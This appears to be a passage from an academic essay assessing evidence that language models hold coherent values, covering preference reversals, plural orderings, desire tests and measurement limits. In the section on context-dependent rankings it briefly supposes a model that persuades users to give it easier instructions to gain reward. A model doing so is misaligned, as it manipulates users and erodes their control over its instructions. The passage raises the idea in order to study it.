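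People's preferences are often incoherent too. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. People also give in to temptation when they know it is against their interest. Nobody infers from this that they value nothing. If people can have an evaluative standpoint despite this incoherence, then reversing one moral verdict in five doesn't by itself show that a model lacks one.

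The comparison with people has a limit, though. Meacham and Weisberg also note that we criticise this behaviour in ourselves and try to correct it. The dieter who eats the cake still judges that they shouldn't. Reversal rates don't show whether a model's reversals also go against a judgment it holds, so answering that question requires tests of revision.

Instability can also arise at one stage of a decision and leave the rest intact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human choice in which a person first evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as honesty or helpfulness, then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, and finally decides. The weighing depends on context. If something similar were true of a language model, it might consistently rate one reply as more honest and another as kinder, yet choose differently because a new wording changed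 how it weighed honesty against kindness. A test that records only which reply it picks would miss that its ratings had stayed the same.

### Four readings of the evidence

The case for emergent value systems rests on the finding that more capable models choose more consistently across very different tests, including tests of preference cycles, lotteries and open questions. One growing system of values would explain all of these improvements, but so would a more accurate and less noisy summary of human judgment. The weak point is therefore the further claim by Mazeika and colleagues that the utilities inferred from these choices guide what models do.

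Ajayi and colleagues argue that we can rely on someone only if we know how they will act when their reasons change, so real values must extend to new cases. Models fail to meet this standard when a consideration they seem to care about favors an option more strongly, yet they choose that option less often. The researchers rule out random noise as the cause because it would affect every subject equally, and the failures are concentrated in subjects such as religion and personal freedom. But noise could still explain this pattern, because the same amount reverses more choices when a model values the options almost equally, and contested subjects may contain more of these close choices.

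Their own predictive test also points to a milder conclusion. They fitted a formula to some of each model's choices, using the tier and the comparison statement, and tested it on the rest. Given one answer that favoured the ladder's option and one that did not, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when they shuffled the tiers. The models respond to the considerations on the ladders, but unevenly. This is a good reason not to trust them with fine distinctions, though it gives little reason to deny that they have preferences.

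Plural orderings are appealing because they explain both the order and the disorder in a model's preferences. Language models learn from millions of authors with incompatible values and then from the feedback of many people, so a single ranking would be surprising. Chawla and colleagues call the resulting mix of orderings a "parliament of thoughts". They also point out that each user receives only one answer, so a model's average ranking can look stable while two users get advice based on different orderings.

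Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they contained several orderings, and they have no independent check that the orderings correspond to anything inside the network. Even a model that did contain several orderings could have a single standpoint. A judge who cares about both mercy and fairness has one standpoint because she weighs them against each other before passing sentence. A model would lack this unity if whichever ordering happened to be active settled the matter alone. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking at models' written reasoning and activations, which might show whether any weighing takes place.

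Zhou and Ackerman's reading is the most sceptical. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* argues that we show we value something by acting to achieve it, and that until there is evidence of this in models, we should assume they don't have desires. In their comparison of texts, 88.1% of the 59 features they tracked moved in the direction the judges liked when models were urged to try harder. When models were offered a preferred outcome, 52.5% did, which is about what would be expected by chance.

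The study has no human comparison, as a reader of the post pointed out, and people might also write about bicycle lanes equally well for pandas and for cockroaches. Besides, Street builds standpoints out of judgments about reasons, and someone can sincerely judge that she has reason to exercise but stay on the sofa. Even then, she will usually feel some pull, make an excuse or set an alarm for tomorrow. If nothing followed from a model's ranking, it would be hard to say why it counts as a judgment about reasons. Something does seem to follow, though not extra effort, judging by Slama and colleagues' results on advice and refusals and the link that Nahum and colleagues found between reported motivation and choice of task.

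These readings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A single model could rank most outcomes consistently, respond unevenly to small improvements, use several different orderings in hard cases, and write no better when the writing serves outcomes it prefers. The evidence is compatible with many current models being like this. The remaining dispute is about which of these facts would justify saying that a model has "values", and on Street's account none of them settles that question.

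### A ranking for one context

Another objection is that the fitted utilities may be accurate only for the setting in which they were measured. Most surveys put a bare question to the default assistant, with no instructions and no earlier conversation. Mazeika and colleagues can reply that their results apply more broadly, because the rankings they tested held up under translation and long stretches of technical text, though not under a one-line instruction to be a politician.

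Zhi-Xuan and colleagues provide a way to make the objection precise. Suppose that a system's reward R depends on the state of the world s and on its context c, such as its current instructions. Within any one context, its preferences are coherent. Whether it has a single set of preferences overall depends on how it treats changes of context. It might simply add up its rewards over time:

$$U=\sum_t R(s_t,c_t)$$

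A system like this would have a reason to seek contexts where reward comes easily, perhaps by persuading a user to give it simpler instructions. A system could instead have no preference between any two sequences of contexts. It would do its best within each context without trying to influence which came next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this local completeness and propose it as a way to keep general-purpose assistants working like tools.

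The two systems could give identical answers to a survey, but only the first has a point of view that applies to everything it does. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test whether a model tries to influence its own instructions or role without being asked to choose. Wang and colleagues found firm preferences among tasks, but their prompt invited the models to pick one. They did not test whether a model would steer an ordinary conversation towards the tasks it likes.

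### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Even a ranking that held in every context would leave out the reasons for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. Suppose two advisers both rank mosquito nets above a library and a library above a park, one because of the lives saved and the other because of the cost. The same utility function fits both rankings. We would need to know the advisers' reasons to predict that, if offered an expensive vaccination campaign, the first would rank it at the top and the second at the bottom.

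These tests measure a disposition to choose, but "preference" can also mean a liking, or a judgment that one option is better all things considered. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the substitution of preferences for values in AI training to the economic theory of revealed preference. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper, it criticizes the use of human preferences as a guide for training AI. The criticism applies at least as well to measuring a model's own values, since we know much less about what lies behind a model's choices than behind a person's.

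Language models seem to have learned much about richer concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, and can often apply these concepts correctly. But an anthropologist can learn what counts as an insult to someone's ancestors without thinking that anyone has reason to avoid it. A model that uses evaluative words well has some of what a standpoint requires, but researchers would still need to show that it treats what those words describe as giving it reasons.

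The table sets out how far each kind of measurement can go by itself.

| Measurement | What it can support | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices fitted with a utility function | The model ranks a fixed list consistently under one way of asking | That the ranking produces the choices, or that reasons lie behind it |
| Small improvements to one option | The model responds to a consideration as it gets stronger | That a reversal is a conflict of values and not a near-tie |
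| Repeated choices fitted with several orderings | A mixture predicts the choices better than one ordering does | That each ordering is a separate outlook |
| Reworded questions | The answer depends, or does not depend, on the wording | That a changed answer is a fault, if the new wording adds a reason |
| Advice, choice of task and effort | The ranking affects behaviour in the setting tested | That a model has no values because it makes no extra effort |
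| Long conversations and persuasion | Answers persist or shift as text accumulates | That a shift comes from good reasons and not from compliance |
| Assigned roles | Preferences depend on the character the model presents | That one agent does, or does not, lie behind all the characters |
| Probes and steering | The network carries information about preferences, and steering can show that it affects choices | That the model judges anything to be a reason |
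| Comparisons before and after training | Training strengthens or weakens consistency | That a more consistent model has better judgment |
| Answers translated into logic | The model's judgments contradict or fit one another | That the model would keep a contradiction once it noticed it |
| Showing a model its own conflicting judgments | The model revises in a principled way, if controls rule out compliance | That the revision lasts beyond the conversation |
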